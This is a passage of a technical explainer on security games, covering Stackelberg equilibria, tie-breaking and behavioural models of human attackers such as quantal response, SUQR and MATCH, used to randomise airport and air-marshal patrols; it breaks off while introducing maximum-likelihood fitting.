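# Modelling adversaries in security games: bounded rationality, uncertain preferences and uncertain surveillance

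## The security game and what its standard solution assumes

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards, patrols or inspections to protect every target, and an attacker, who chooses one target to strike. Its main use is to work out how the defender should randomise. An airport police force with a few dog teams cannot cover every terminal at once, and if it keeps to a timetable, anyone who watches for a few weeks will learn when each terminal is unguarded. A random schedule prevents this, but the police still have to choose the odds of guarding each terminal. Equal odds waste guards on places that matter little. Setting the odds in proportion to each target's value is better, but *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) points out that this still doesn't account for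 an attacker who learns the odds and adjusts.

The security game model grew out of the Stackelberg game, which economists first used for two competing firms. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a course of action, and a follower observes it and reacts. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) analysed leaders who commit to a randomised plan. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a scheduling program called ARMOR in August 2007, as *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) reports. The US Federal Air Marshal Service put a related program, IRIS, into limited use in October 2009.

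### Targets, guards and payoffs

The defender has fewer resources, such as guards, than targets to protect. A pure strategy for the defender is one specific assignment of guards to targets, and a pure strategy for the attacker is the choice of a single target. A player using a mixed strategy chooses among pure strategies at random with fixed probabilities.

The defender's mixed strategy can be impractically long to write out in full. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, count about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to place 10 guards on 100 targets. They avoid listing these placements by assuming that payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether it is protected, not on which guard protects it or what happens at the other targets. The defender's plan can then be described by one number per target, the coverage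 probability $c_t$, which is the chance that target $t$ is protected when the attack comes. If she protects targets 1 and 2 on half of all days and targets 2 and 3 on the other half, the coverage probabilities are 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

If the guards are interchangeable and can go anywhere, the defender can turn any such set of numbers into an actual schedule, provided each number is between 0 and 1 and they add up to no more than the number of guards. Air marshals have less freedom because a marshal who flies out must also fly back, so the model needs extra constraints on which targets a single guard can cover together.

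Each target carries four payoffs. If the attacker strikes a protected target, the defender gets a reward $R_d(t)$ and he gets a penalty $P_a(t)$. If he strikes an unprotected one, she gets a penalty $P_d(t)$ and he gets a reward $R_a(t)$. The labels say nothing about sign, and a "penalty" may be zero. The model requires only that protection helps her and hurts him, so $R_d(t) > P_d(t)$ and $R_a(t) > P_a(t)$ at every target. The expected payoffs from an attack on target $t$ are

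$$U_d(t) = c_t R_d(t) + (1 - c_t) P_d(t)$$

for the defender and

$$U_a(t) = c_t P_a(t) + (1 - c_t) R_a(t)$$

for the attacker.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Most security games are general-sum, so the payoffs need not cancel. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that none of the deployed applications is zero-sum. An attacker may care about the cost of mounting the attack or its propaganda value when neither matters much to the defender.

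### Commitment and the strong Stackelberg equilibrium

The defender moves first because she has to be there every day, while the attacker can watch and choose when to attack. Moving first never hurts a player who can commit to a mixed strategy, and it often helps.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to show that a player can gain by committing to a strategy, and can gain more by committing to a randomized one. One player chooses up or down, and the other chooses left or right. Up earns her 1 against left and 3 against right, while down earns her 0 and 2. He gets 1 if the outcome is up and left or down and right, and nothing otherwise. When both move at once, up is better for her whatever he does, so he plays left and she gets 1. If she commits to down, he plays right and she gets 2. If she commits to playing up with probability 0.49 and down with 0.51, right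 is still better for him, and her expected payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As she raises the probability of up towards 0.5, her expected payoff approaches 2.5.

The defender's gain from randomising depends on the attacker knowing the odds but not the draw. An attacker may know, for example, that a dog team visits the terminal on 40 per cent of mornings without knowing whether it will come this morning. If he could see each day's draw before acting, randomising would gain the defender nothing over the best fixed plan. The commitment must also be binding, not just announced. In Conitzer's game, the player who commits would otherwise always be tempted to switch back to up, and her opponent would expect it.

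The standard solution of a security game is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. It has three parts:

1. For every coverage plan, the attacker chooses a target with the highest expected payoff for him.
2. If several targets tie for that place, he chooses the one among them that is best for the defender.
3. The defender chooses the plan that earns her the most, given that he responds in this way.

The standard solution is easy to compute in principle. For each target, a linear program (an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints, which computers solve quickly) finds the defender's best plan among those that make that target a best choice for the attacker. The defender then chooses the best of these plans.

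### The two-target game

*Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* (Yin, Jain and colleagues, 2011) gives a one-guard example small enough to solve by hand.

| | Defender, target covered | Defender, target uncovered | Attacker, target covered | Attacker, target uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Target 2 | 0 | −10 | −1 | 1 |

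For the attacker, the targets differ only in the chance of meeting the guard, but the defender strongly prefers an attack on target 1. That attack cannot hurt her and may earn her 10, while an attack on target 2 earns her 0 at best.

Suppose the guard is always on duty, so that $c_2 = 1 - c_1$. The attacker then expects a payoff of $1 - 2c_1$ at target 1 and $2c_1 - 1$ at target 2. The defender expects $10c_1$ if the attacker picks target 1 and $-10c_1$ if the attacker picks target 2.

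If the guard is always at target 1, the attacker goes to target 2 and the defender loses 10. If the guard is always at target 2, he goes to target 1, which is unguarded, and she gets 0. She can do better by randomizing where the guard goes. While $c_1$ is below one half, he prefers target 1, and her payoff rises with her coverage there, from 4 at $c_1 = 0.4$ to 4.9 at $c_1 = 0.49$. Above one half he switches to target 2, and at $c_1 = 0.51$ her payoff is −5.1.

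The standard solution puts the defender at exactly one half, where the attacker expects 0 from either target and has no reason to prefer one. Under the tie-breaking rule he attacks target 1, and her payoff is 5. If coverage of target 2 is even slightly lower, he attacks target 2 instead, and her payoff is about −5.

Posting the guard permanently at target 2 earns the defender 0 wherever the attacker goes, and no other plan guarantees her as much. Game theorists call this a maximin strategy because its worst case is the best available. Any payoff above 0 that the standard solution predicts depends on a forecast of the attacker's choice.

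This gap would not arise in a zero-sum game. If the attacker's payoffs were the negatives of the defender's, he would get −10 at target 1 if it were guarded and 0 if not, and 0 at target 2 if it were guarded and 10 if not. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender would then always guard target 2 and get 0. The attacker would again be indifferent between the targets, but now the defender would be too. In a zero-sum game, targets that give the attacker equal payoffs also give the defender equal payoffs, so the Stackelberg and maximin strategies coincide.

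### Ties

The first reason for assuming that an indifferent attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour is technical. If he breaks ties against her, as in the weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the game may have no solution. In the two-target game, her payoff would rise towards 5 as $c_1$ approached one half from below, then drop to −5 at one half. She could improve any plan with $c_1$ below one half by raising $c_1$ slightly.

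The second reason is that the defender can usually break the tie herself. If she moves one percentage point of coverage from target 1 to target 2, target 1 becomes strictly better for the attacker and she gets 4.9. She can make her loss as small as she likes by moving less coverage. Kiekintveld and colleagues take this argument from von Stengel and Zamir, and most of the later literature repeats it.

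Ties are common, though. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, call them "a fundamentally recurring situation", because an algorithm that avoids wasting coverage tends to make targets equally attractive to the attacker. The worked example in a survey by Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), *Stackelberg Security Games*, contains such a tie. It has four targets, two guards, and equilibrium coverage of one half, one third, one half and two thirds. The attacker's expected payoff is exactly 0 at all four targets. The defender's is −0.5 at target 1, which the attacker chooses under the tie-breaking rule, and about −4.7 at target 4.

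Guo and colleagues also show that the nudge can fail when guards must follow fixed rounds. In one example, a single guard either makes a round of targets 1, 2 and 3 or stands at target 4. The attacker gets 1, 2, 3 or 4 for a success at the respective target, and −1, −2, −3 or −8 for a failure. The standard solution splits the guard's time evenly, so targets 1, 2 and 3 tie at 0 for the attacker. The tie-breaking rule then has him attack target 2, where the defender earns 100 for a capture and loses nothing for a miss, which would give her an expected payoff of 50. But no nudge can make him strictly prefer target 2. He prefers target 3 if the guard spends slightly less time on the round and target 1 if the guard spends slightly more, and the defender's payoff is close to 0 in both cases. A different plan, with 9/14 of the guard's time on the round, leads him to attack target 4 and earns her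 nearly 8.8.

To measure how often this happens, Guo and colleagues generated random games in ten settings, with 400 to 800 targets and three or five guards on fixed rounds. In 18 to 38 per cent of the games, depending on the setting, the defender's payoff in the standard solution was higher than any nudge could secure, and in 4 to 14 per cent another plan had a better guarantee. Because the games were randomly generated, these rates are weak evidence about any particular port or airline. The problem does not arise if guards may skip any stop on their rounds and the target the attacker is meant to choose has some coverage that can be removed.

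Even where the nudge works, a small error by the attacker can leave the defender much worse off. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an equilibrium unstable if the follower has another equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is either a pure strategy and stable, or a mixed strategy and unstable. In the unstable case, the leader can still get nearly the promised value by shifting her strategy slightly, so that the follower strictly prefers the reply she wants. But the smaller the shift, the smaller the error that would lead the follower to choose the worse reply for her.

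The theorem applies to games in which every cell of the payoff table can vary freely. A game with two targets and one guard meets this condition, but larger security games repeat the same few payoffs across many cells. For those games, the theorem strongly suggests the same result but does not prove it. This is still awkward for security games research, which mainly produces random schedules.

The default is still to break ties in the defender's favour. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), a paper on two-level optimisation, uses this rule in a security game and reports that the optimised plan cuts the defender's expected loss by about 80 per cent compared with uniform coverage.

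### What the solution takes for granted

The standard solution depends on the attacker behaving as forecast, and ties are only the most visible case of this. The solution rests on four assumptions, and the two-target game shows how much each one matters. Suppose the defender follows the standard advice, including the nudge, and covers target 1 with probability 0.49 and target 2 with probability 0.51. Her expected payoff is 4.9.

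The standard solution assumes that the attacker makes no mistakes. He expects 0.02 at target 1 and −0.02 at target 2, and the solution relies on him to act on that difference every time. If he chose between them by tossing a coin, the defender's expected payoff would fall to 0. Real attackers are presumably between these extremes. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) describes suboptimal responses as fairly common in practice. The usual fix is quantal response, a model in which the attacker chooses better targets more often but not always.

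The standard solution also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's preferences. Suppose he values a success at target 2 at 1.1 instead of 1, perhaps because it would attract more television coverage. His expected payoff there is then about 0.03, compared with 0.02 at the other target, so he attacks target 2. An error of 10 per cent in one of the attacker's four payoffs has changed the defender's expected payoff from 4.9 to −4.9. Korzhyk and colleagues observe that the attacker does not need to know the defender's preferences, only her coverage plan.

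The third assumption is that the attacker knows the defender's mixed strategy exactly. Suppose he instead watches for a single day and takes what he sees as typical. The guard is at target 1 on 49 per cent of days. If the attacker sees the guard there, he concludes that target 2 is open and attacks it; otherwise he attacks target 1. The defender's expected payoff is then about 0.1. Watching for longer would help the attacker, and in this game it would also help the defender, but telling a probability of 0.49 from one of 0.51 takes a great many days. Yin and colleagues add that the defender may not carry out her strategy as planned, since a dog team can be called away, and that the attacker may mistake a passing car for a patrol. Some attackers may not watch at all, particularly if the guards work undercover, in which case a model with simultaneous moves may fit better.

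Finally, the standard solution assumes one attacker and one defender. Either may be a group, such as a police force or a terrorist organisation, as long as it acts as one. The airport and air-marshal programs allow for several types of attacker with different payoffs, each with some probability of being the one who attacks, but they don't model several attacking at once. If two attackers struck the two targets on the same day, and payoffs added up, the defender's expected payoff would be 4.9 − 4.9 = 0.

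The early modellers had good reasons for these assumptions. The police at Los Angeles airport had no better model available. Jain and colleagues list the alternatives of the time: schedules made by hand, which fall into patterns because people are poor at producing random sequences; weighted dice; and patrols based on where past incidents occurred, which lag behind any attacker who adapts. A terrorist group planning a single large attack also has strong reason to watch carefully and choose well. And perfect rationality gave modellers a single, definite attacker that fast algorithms could handle, whereas psychology offered many models of human choice and little agreement on which suited security.

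Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, call perfect rationality "a reasonable starting point for the first generation of deployed systems". They object, however, that a defender's plan based on this assumption may fail against people who decide in some other way, and that it doesn't exploit the mistakes people are known to make.

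## Modelling an attacker who makes mistakes

An attacker can make mistakes when he judges the odds of meeting a guard, weighs what he might win or lose, or compares the targets. Some of his errors will be random, so that he picks different targets on different days, and others will push him the same way every time. Psychology and economics offer models of both kinds, but *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) reports no consensus on which model fits people best. The choice makes a large difference to the defender. In the two-target game, different models put the guard at target 1 on anywhere from one day in twelve to nearly half of all days.

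### Nearly optimal choices and anchoring

The smallest change to the standard solution is to assume that the attacker may settle for a target that is nearly the best. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, built this into a method called COBRA, short for Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption. The attacker may choose any target whose expected payoff to him is within a margin ε of the highest, and the defender maximises her payoff against whichever of these choices is worst for her. She plans for the worst case as a precaution; the method assigns no probabilities to the attacker's choices and does not assume that he wants to hurt her.

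Suppose the defender in the two-target game covers target 1 with probability $0.5 - d$ and target 2 with probability $0.5 + d$. The attacker then expects $2d$ at target 1 and $-2d$ at target 2, a gap of $4d$. If ε is 0.5, the defender needs $d = 0.125$ to rule out an attack on target 2, and her payoff is 3.75. The one-percentage-point shift in the standard solution corresponds to $d = 0.01$, which rules out an attack on target 2 only if the attacker notices a gap of 0.04.

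COBRA also allows for an attacker who misperceives the odds. People who know nothing about a set of events tend to treat them as equally likely, and they are slow to give up this starting point as evidence comes in. Psychologists call this an anchoring bias. If the defender uses assignment $i$ with probability $x_i$, and there are $|X|$ possible assignments, the attacker acts as if the probability were

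$$x'_i = \frac{\alpha}{|X|} + (1 - \alpha)x_i.$$

The parameter α sets how far the attacker's beliefs move from the true probabilities (α = 0) towards treating every assignment of guards as equally likely (α = 1). With three guards and eight gates there are 56 assignments, and an attacker with α = 1 believes that each gate has a guard three-eighths of the time, whatever the defender does. The modeller sets α lower if the attacker is likely to watch for longer. Pita and colleagues preferred this rule to Bayesian updating partly because the police don't know which days the attacker watched. They chose the linear form over an alternative based on odds because it fits into the mixed-integer linear program that their method uses.

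Anchoring alone changes nothing in the two-target game, because the attacker still thinks target 1 is slightly less guarded. It has a large effect when combined with a margin. At α = 0.5 the attacker perceives only half the gap, so the defender has to double $d$ to 0.25 to keep him away from target 2, and her payoff falls to 2.5.

When ε and α are both 0, COBRA gives the standard solution, including its assumption that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. If ε is more than twice the attacker's largest payoff, COBRA gives the maximin strategy. In a zero-sum game without anchoring, ε makes no difference, because any mistake the attacker makes benefits the defender.

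The weakness of the method is that its protection ends abruptly at a cutoff. At $d = 0.125$ the defender is safe from an attacker who overlooks a gap just under 0.5, but one who overlooks a gap of exactly 0.5 may attack target 2, which gives the defender a payoff of −3.75. Pita, John and colleagues (2012) make this criticism of the earlier method in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, and it is hard to see what evidence would justify any particular cutoff.

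### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles, replaces both the probabilities and the payoffs with distorted versions. Yang and colleagues adapt it to security games by having the attacker choose the target with the highest "prospect":

$$\text{prospect}(t) = \pi(c_t)\,V(P_a(t)) + \pi(1 - c_t)\,V(R_a(t)).$$

The weighting function π describes how people perceive a probability $x$:

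$$\pi(x) = \frac{x^\gamma}{\left(x^\gamma + (1-x)^\gamma\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

When γ is below 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. At γ = 0.64, the value that Żychowski and Mańdziuk use, a 10 per cent chance gets a weight of about 0.18 and a 90 per cent chance gets about 0.74. The two weights add up to less than 1, so they are not probabilities.

The value function $V$ measures an outcome $C$ against a reference point, which Yang and colleagues put at zero:

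$$V(C) = \begin{cases} C^{a} & \text{if } C \ge 0 \\ -\theta(-C)^{b} & \text{if } C < 0. \end{cases}$$

Typical values are 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for θ. With these values, each extra point won or lost matters a little less than the last, and a loss counts a little more than twice as much as an equal gain. When Yang and colleagues fitted the parameters to people playing as attackers, they got exponents of 1 for gains and 0.6 for losses, with θ at 2.2 and γ at 0.6.

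At one gate in their online game, a guard is present with probability 0.59, and the player wins 8 points if the gate is unguarded and loses 3 if it is guarded. The expected payoff is 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3, or about 1.5. With the typical values and γ = 0.64, the prospect is about −0.5, so this attacker sees the gate as a bad bet even though its expected payoff is positive.

In the basic model, the attacker has distorted views but acts on them without error, so the defender's payoff can still drop sharply when two prospects are nearly equal. Prospect theory changes nothing in the two-target game, because both targets offer the attacker the same win and the same loss. He attacks whichever has less coverage, as a perfectly rational attacker would, so the defender's best plan is still the nudge. Yang and colleagues also tried a version that adds COBRA's margin, with ε measured in prospects instead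 of expected payoffs.

### Quantal response

In quantal response, the attacker can choose any target, but the more a mistake would cost him, the less likely he is to make it. He attacks target $t$ with probability

$$q_t = \frac{e^{\lambda U_a(t)}}{\sum_s e^{\lambda U_a(s)}}.$$

The rationality parameter λ runs from 0, where the attacker chooses at random, to infinity, where he always chooses the best target. How much more likely he is to choose one target than another depends on the difference in their expected payoffs. At λ = 0.76, he is about twice as likely to choose a target as one worth a point less to him, and about ten times as likely to choose it as one worth three points less.

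The model describes an attacker who understands the problem and wants the best target but misjudges each target's worth by a random amount. If the errors are independent across targets and follow a suitable extreme value distribution, the formula follows exactly. The model came into game theory from economists' models of choice among discrete options, for which Daniel McFadden shared a Nobel prize in 2000. In the original game-theoretic version, all players make errors. Yang and colleagues give errors only to the attacker, since the defender has a computer to work out her plan and a random departure from the best plan can only hurt her.

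They also explain why they did not use level-k reasoning, a model that predicts human play well in many games where both sides move at once. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level 0, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. The model describes how far ahead people reason when they guess what an opponent will do. An attacker who has seen the coverage plan does not need to guess, because he can work out what each target is worth from the plan and his own payoffs. He can still make mistakes when he compares the targets, and quantal response models those mistakes. Level-k reasoning fits better if he has not seen the plan.

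### Quantal response in the two-target game

In the two-target game the defender can find her best plan against quantal response with a short calculation. The gap between the attacker's expected payoffs is $4d$, so he attacks target 1 with probability $1/(1 + e^{-4\lambda d})$. His chance of attacking target 1 minus his chance of attacking target 2 is $\tanh(2\lambda d)$, a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as $d$ grows. The defender expects $5 - 10d$ from an attack on target 1 and exactly the negative of that from an attack on target 2. Her expected payoff is therefore

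$$U_d = \tanh(2\lambda d)\,(5 - 10d).$$

The first factor measures how reliably the attacker goes where the defender wants, and the second is her payoff when he does. Moving coverage to target 2 raises the first factor and lowers the second.

The standard strategy has $d = 0$, which makes the first factor 0. The defender therefore earns nothing at any finite λ, although the strategy's value in the standard solution is 5. The attacker is indifferent, so he splits his attacks evenly and her gains and losses cancel. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, a quantal attacker splits his attacks equally among tied targets, so the standard solution overstates its value whenever those targets are worth different amounts to the defender.

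At λ = 1, the best $d$ is about 0.23. The guard is then at target 1 on 27 per cent of days, the attacker chooses target 1 with probability 0.72, and the defender earns about 1.16, compared with 0.10 under the nudged plan.

| λ | Best $d$ | Coverage of target 1 | Chance of attack on target 1 | Defender's payoff | Payoff of the nudged plan ($d = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 1.16 | 0.10 |
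| 5 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 3.19 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 3.88 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.485 | 1.00 | 4.83 | 4.72 |

The nudge is good advice only against an attacker who is almost perfectly rational. As λ falls towards 0, the best $d$ rises towards a limit of 0.25, so even against an attacker who chooses almost at random, the defender should keep the guard at target 1 about a quarter of the time. When λ is 0, every plan gives her a payoff of 0.

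A wrong guess about λ lowers the defender's payoff here, but she keeps most of it. If she plans for λ = 10 and the true value is 1, she earns 0.73 instead of 1.16. If she plans for 1 and the true value is 10, she earns 2.70 instead of 3.88.

### Subjective utility

Quantal response still assumes that the attacker's estimates are centred on the true expected payoffs. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, keep the random choice and drop that assumption. In their model, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), the attacker scores each target by adding up three of its visible features:

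$$\hat{U}_a(t) = w_1 c_t + w_2 R_a(t) + w_3 P_a(t), \qquad q_t = \frac{e^{\hat{U}_a(t)}}{\sum_s e^{\hat{U}_a(s)}}.$$

The model has no separate λ, because multiplying all three weights by the same number would have the same effect as changing λ. Abbasi, Short and colleagues (2015) point out in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* that the resulting model is mathematically a conditional logit, a standard model of discrete choice.

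Nguyen and colleagues add the chance of meeting a guard to the attacker's payoffs, although in principle that chance should multiply what the attacker stands to lose. They suggest that people use a simple rule of thumb instead of multiplying, and cite older work in psychology in which plain weighted sums predicted well. A better fit does not prove that attackers think this way, but the defender mainly needs accurate predictions.

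Nguyen and colleagues estimated weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty, using data from 33 people who each played ten games. With these weights, one more point of reward offsets about 3.8 percentage points of extra coverage, and a penalty one point milder offsets about 1.5. At the gate with coverage of 0.59, a reward of 8 and a penalty of −3, an attacker who maximised expected payoff would accept 3.7 percentage points of extra coverage for one more point of reward, and 5.4 for a penalty one point milder. By that standard, the players gave reward about the right weight and penalty far too little, whereas prospect theory, with its emphasis on losses, would lead one to expect the opposite.

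The additive form also means that coverage deters attacks equally whatever the stakes. Raising a target's coverage by ten percentage points cuts the odds of an attack on it, relative to any other target, by about 63 per cent, whether the target is worth 1 point or 10. In quantal response, extra coverage does little to deter attacks on a target where the attacker has little to win or lose.

The two models give different forecasts in the two-target game. Rewards and penalties are the same at both targets, so only the coverage weight matters. With the fitted weights, the attacker behaves like a quantal responder with a λ of about 4.9, and the defender's best $d$ is about 0.14, with an expected payoff of about 3.2. Quantal response with λ = 0.76, a value that Yang and colleagues derived from players of similar eight-gate games, gives a best $d$ of 0.24 and a payoff of 0.9. Rewards and penalties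 in those games ran up to 10 points, while the attacker in the two-target game wins or loses a single point, so the experiments can't show which forecast is right at such low stakes.

### MATCH: limiting the damage without a behavioural model

All of these models ask the defender to say something about how the attacker thinks. Pita and colleagues (2012) proposed a method called MATCH that doesn't. It still starts from the attacker's best target, $t^*$, but it restricts how much the defender can lose if he goes anywhere else. If γ is the payoff she plans on, the plan must satisfy

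$$\gamma - U_d(t) \le \beta\,\bigl(U_a(t^*) - U_a(t)\bigr)$$

for every target $t$ that is not fully covered, and γ can be no more than what she earns at $t^*$. The method then makes γ as large as possible. In words, a deviation may cost her at most β times what it costs him. If β is 2, a mistake that costs him one point may cost her up to two.

This removes COBRA's sharp cutoff, because the harm that an attacker's mistake can do to the defender is limited in proportion to the size of the mistake. It also handles ties, because an attacker who switches between tied targets loses nothing, so the switch must not harm the defender.

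In the two-target game, a switch from target 1 to target 2 costs the attacker $4d$ and costs the defender $10 - 20d$. Setting the second equal to β times the first gives

$$d = \frac{5}{10 + 2\beta}.$$

At β = 0, $d$ is 0.5, so target 2 is always guarded, which is the maximin strategy. As β grows, $d$ shrinks towards 0 and the plan approaches the standard solution. Pita and colleagues show that MATCH has these two limits in security games generally.

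They set β to 1 in all their experiments because they reason that the defender should lose no more than the attacker does. They consider it an advantage that β, unlike λ, does not have to be re-estimated for each new game. In the two-target game, β = 1 gives $d = 0.42$. The guard is at target 1 one day in twelve, and the defender earns 0.83 if the attacker chooses target 1. Against a quantal attacker with λ = 1 she would earn 0.57, about half of what she could get. This strategy is so cautious because her stakes run to 10 points and his to 1, so limiting her loss to one point for each point he loses is very strict. At β = 10, the guard is at target 1 one day in three, and she earns 3.33 against a perfectly rational attacker and 1.07 against the quantal one. So β also depends on units, because it matters how many of her points count as one of his.

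MATCH still relies partly on assumptions about the attacker's psychology. Its limit on the defender's loss depends on the attacker's expected payoff, so it protects the defender best if the attacker rarely makes mistakes that greatly reduce that payoff. An attacker with a strong bias might make the same large mistake every time, and the defender would then suffer the largest loss the limit permits each time. Nguyen and colleagues produced variants that replace expected payoff with subjective utility, or choose β by trying 100 values against a simulated SUQR attacker. Both variants rely on a behavioural model, which MATCH was meant to avoid.

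*Monotonic Maximin* describes a strategy for a defender who instead assumes only that the attacker chooses better targets at least as often as worse ones. She maximises her worst-case payoff over all such attackers. In the two-target game, an attacker who chooses at random satisfies this assumption, so every plan with $d$ between 0 and 0.5 guarantees the same payoff of 0, and she has to assume more about the attacker to choose among those plans.

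### Objections to quantal response

Quantal response and its variants are the most widely used of these models, and they have drawn the most criticism. One objection is to the assumption that the attacker's errors are independent across targets. In quantal response, the ratio between the probabilities of attacking two targets depends only on those two targets. Suppose an airport's terminal and its car park are equally attractive, so each has a probability of one half. If an analyst then lists the terminal's two doors as separate targets, each as attractive as the terminal was, the model gives each door and the car park a probability of one third. The chance of an attack on the terminal rises to two thirds, although nothing at the airport has changed.

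Mai and Sinha (2022), in *Choices Are Not Independent*, answer this with a nested model, in which the attacker first chooses a group of targets and then a target within the group. With λ absorbed into the utilities $u$, the probability of attacking target $j$ in group $K_n$ is

$$q_j = \frac{W_n^{\sigma_n}}{\sum_m W_m^{\sigma_m}} \cdot \frac{e^{u_j}}{W_n}, \qquad W_n = \sum_{k \in K_n} e^{u_k}.$$

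Each σ lies between 0 and 1. If all of them are 1, the formula is ordinary quantal response. If both groups at the airport have σ = 0.5, the chance of an attack on the terminal is 0.59, and as σ falls to 0 that chance returns to one half. Mai and Sinha have in mind cases like a large forest with thousands of places to set a snare, where a poacher plausibly chooses an area first. The model requires the analyst to divide the targets into groups and find a σ for each. Their evidence for its advantage comes from simulations, which show what the defender gains if attackers choose this way, but not whether they do.

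The objection about payoff scale is more basic. Doubling all of the attacker's payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ can be interpreted only alongside the payoff scale it was estimated on. If an analyst wrote the attacker's payoffs in the two-target game as 10 and −10 instead of 1 and −1, λ = 0.76 would have the same effect as λ = 7.6 on the original scale. The best $d$ would fall from 0.24 to about 0.10, and the defender's forecast payoff would rise from 0.9 to about 3.6. An analyst can reduce this problem by putting a new game on the scale of the games used to estimate λ, but someone still has to decide which outcomes rate a 10. Abbasi and colleagues mention another version of quantal response, in which the probability is proportional to the expected payoff raised to the power λ. Doubling the payoffs doesn't change the probabilities in this version, but adding a constant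 to the payoffs does. The formula also fails when an expected payoff is negative, which happens at one of the two targets whenever $d$ is not 0.

Units are only part of the problem. When Pita and colleagues (2012) re-estimated λ separately for 15 games of the same kind, they got values from 0.01 to 1.39 and concluded that analysts probably cannot pool data from different settings. They had picked the 15 from games in which MATCH had beaten quantal response, so the spread is probably wider than it would be in a fair sample. Even so, a parameter meant to measure a person's rationality should not vary by a factor of more than 100 when the payoffs change. The estimates of λ seem to reflect errors in the rest of the model.

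Those errors most likely come from systematic bias. Quantal response can't describe an attacker who reliably prefers the wrong target, because at any λ above 0 it makes a better target more likely to be chosen than a worse one. The usual fix is to keep the random choice and add the bias to the utility. *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games* (Pita, Yang and colleagues, 2011) does this for anchoring by replacing the true odds with the perceived ones. Yang and colleagues add a bonus for the least covered target, arguing that people are drawn to whatever looks most certain to succeed. In the two-target game this bias would help the defender, since she wants the attacker to choose the less covered target anyway, but it hurts her when losing the least covered target would do severe damage.

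SUQR goes further and estimates its weights from data. Abbasi and colleagues found that combinations of SUQR with prospect theory predicted behaviour better still, in a game where players collected rewards at metro stations while avoiding patrols. But the players gave small probabilities too little weight and large ones too much, the reverse of what prospect theory describes. Players who met an officer only missed the reward, so the game is a poor guide to how a bomber or a smuggler would behave. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume the textbook parameters. A second paper, *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (Abbasi, Sinha and colleagues, 2015), extends SUQR so that an offender's past success or failure affects his next choice.

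Each bias added to the model brings another parameter, and we may not be able to estimate the parameters separately from the data. With anchoring, the defender's payoff in the two-target game becomes $\tanh(2\lambda(1-\alpha)d)(5 - 10d)$. An attacker with λ = 2 and α = 0.5 behaves exactly like one with λ = 1 and no anchoring, so it would be impossible to determine from attacks in this game, however many were recorded, whether he was misjudging the odds or being careless.

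### Choosing a model for the data at hand

An agency that has never suffered an attack has no data from which to estimate λ. Its best options are MATCH and COBRA without anchoring, because the defender can set β and ε according to how much protection she wants rather than as estimates of the attacker's behaviour. MATCH is usually better because it has no cutoff, but she should choose β after comparing her stakes with the attacker's, not set it to 1 by default. Prospect theory can also be used without attack data because decades of laboratory work have already estimated its parameters, but those estimates come from gambles rather than attacks.

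Quantal response is useful when there are only a modest number of attacks to fit, because it has a single parameter, λ, and even a rough value of λ did better than the standard strategy in the two-target game. SUQR is the stronger candidate once there are a few hundred choices across targets that differ in coverage, reward and penalty. In experiments with people, MATCH generally did at least as well as quantal response, and SUQR did better than MATCH in most of the games with a clear winner. SUQR's three weights are also fairly easy to fit, because the likelihood has a single peak. A nested model is worth the extra parameters when there are many targets and they form natural groups on the map.

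Żychowski and Mańdziuk train a neural network to predict the defender's payoff directly from her coverage plan, without an explicit model of the attacker or any knowledge of his preferences or biases. For each game they used 5,000 examples, all from simulated attackers, and few agencies could supply that many from real ones.

How much the defender's plans have varied matters more than the amount of data. In the two-target game, a defender who follows the standard solution exactly will see attacks split evenly between the targets whether λ is 0.1 or 100, so she learns nothing about λ. She has to shift some coverage from one target to the other before she can learn from the attacks how rational the attacker is. She could never learn the SUQR weights on reward and penalty from this game, because the two targets have the same reward and the same penalty.

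## Fitting the attacker model to data and testing it on people

Suppose the defender in the two-target game moves some coverage to target 2, so that $d = 0.1$, and then records 70 attacks on target 1 and 30 on target 2. The attacker's expected payoff was 0.2 at target 1 and −0.2 at target 2, so the 30 attacks on target 2 were mistakes. The defender can estimate λ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes this record most probable. Most studies of attackers' choices use this method.

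### Finding the best-fitting parameters

If $n_t$ of the $n$ attacks fall on target $t$, the log-likelihood of λ under quantal response is

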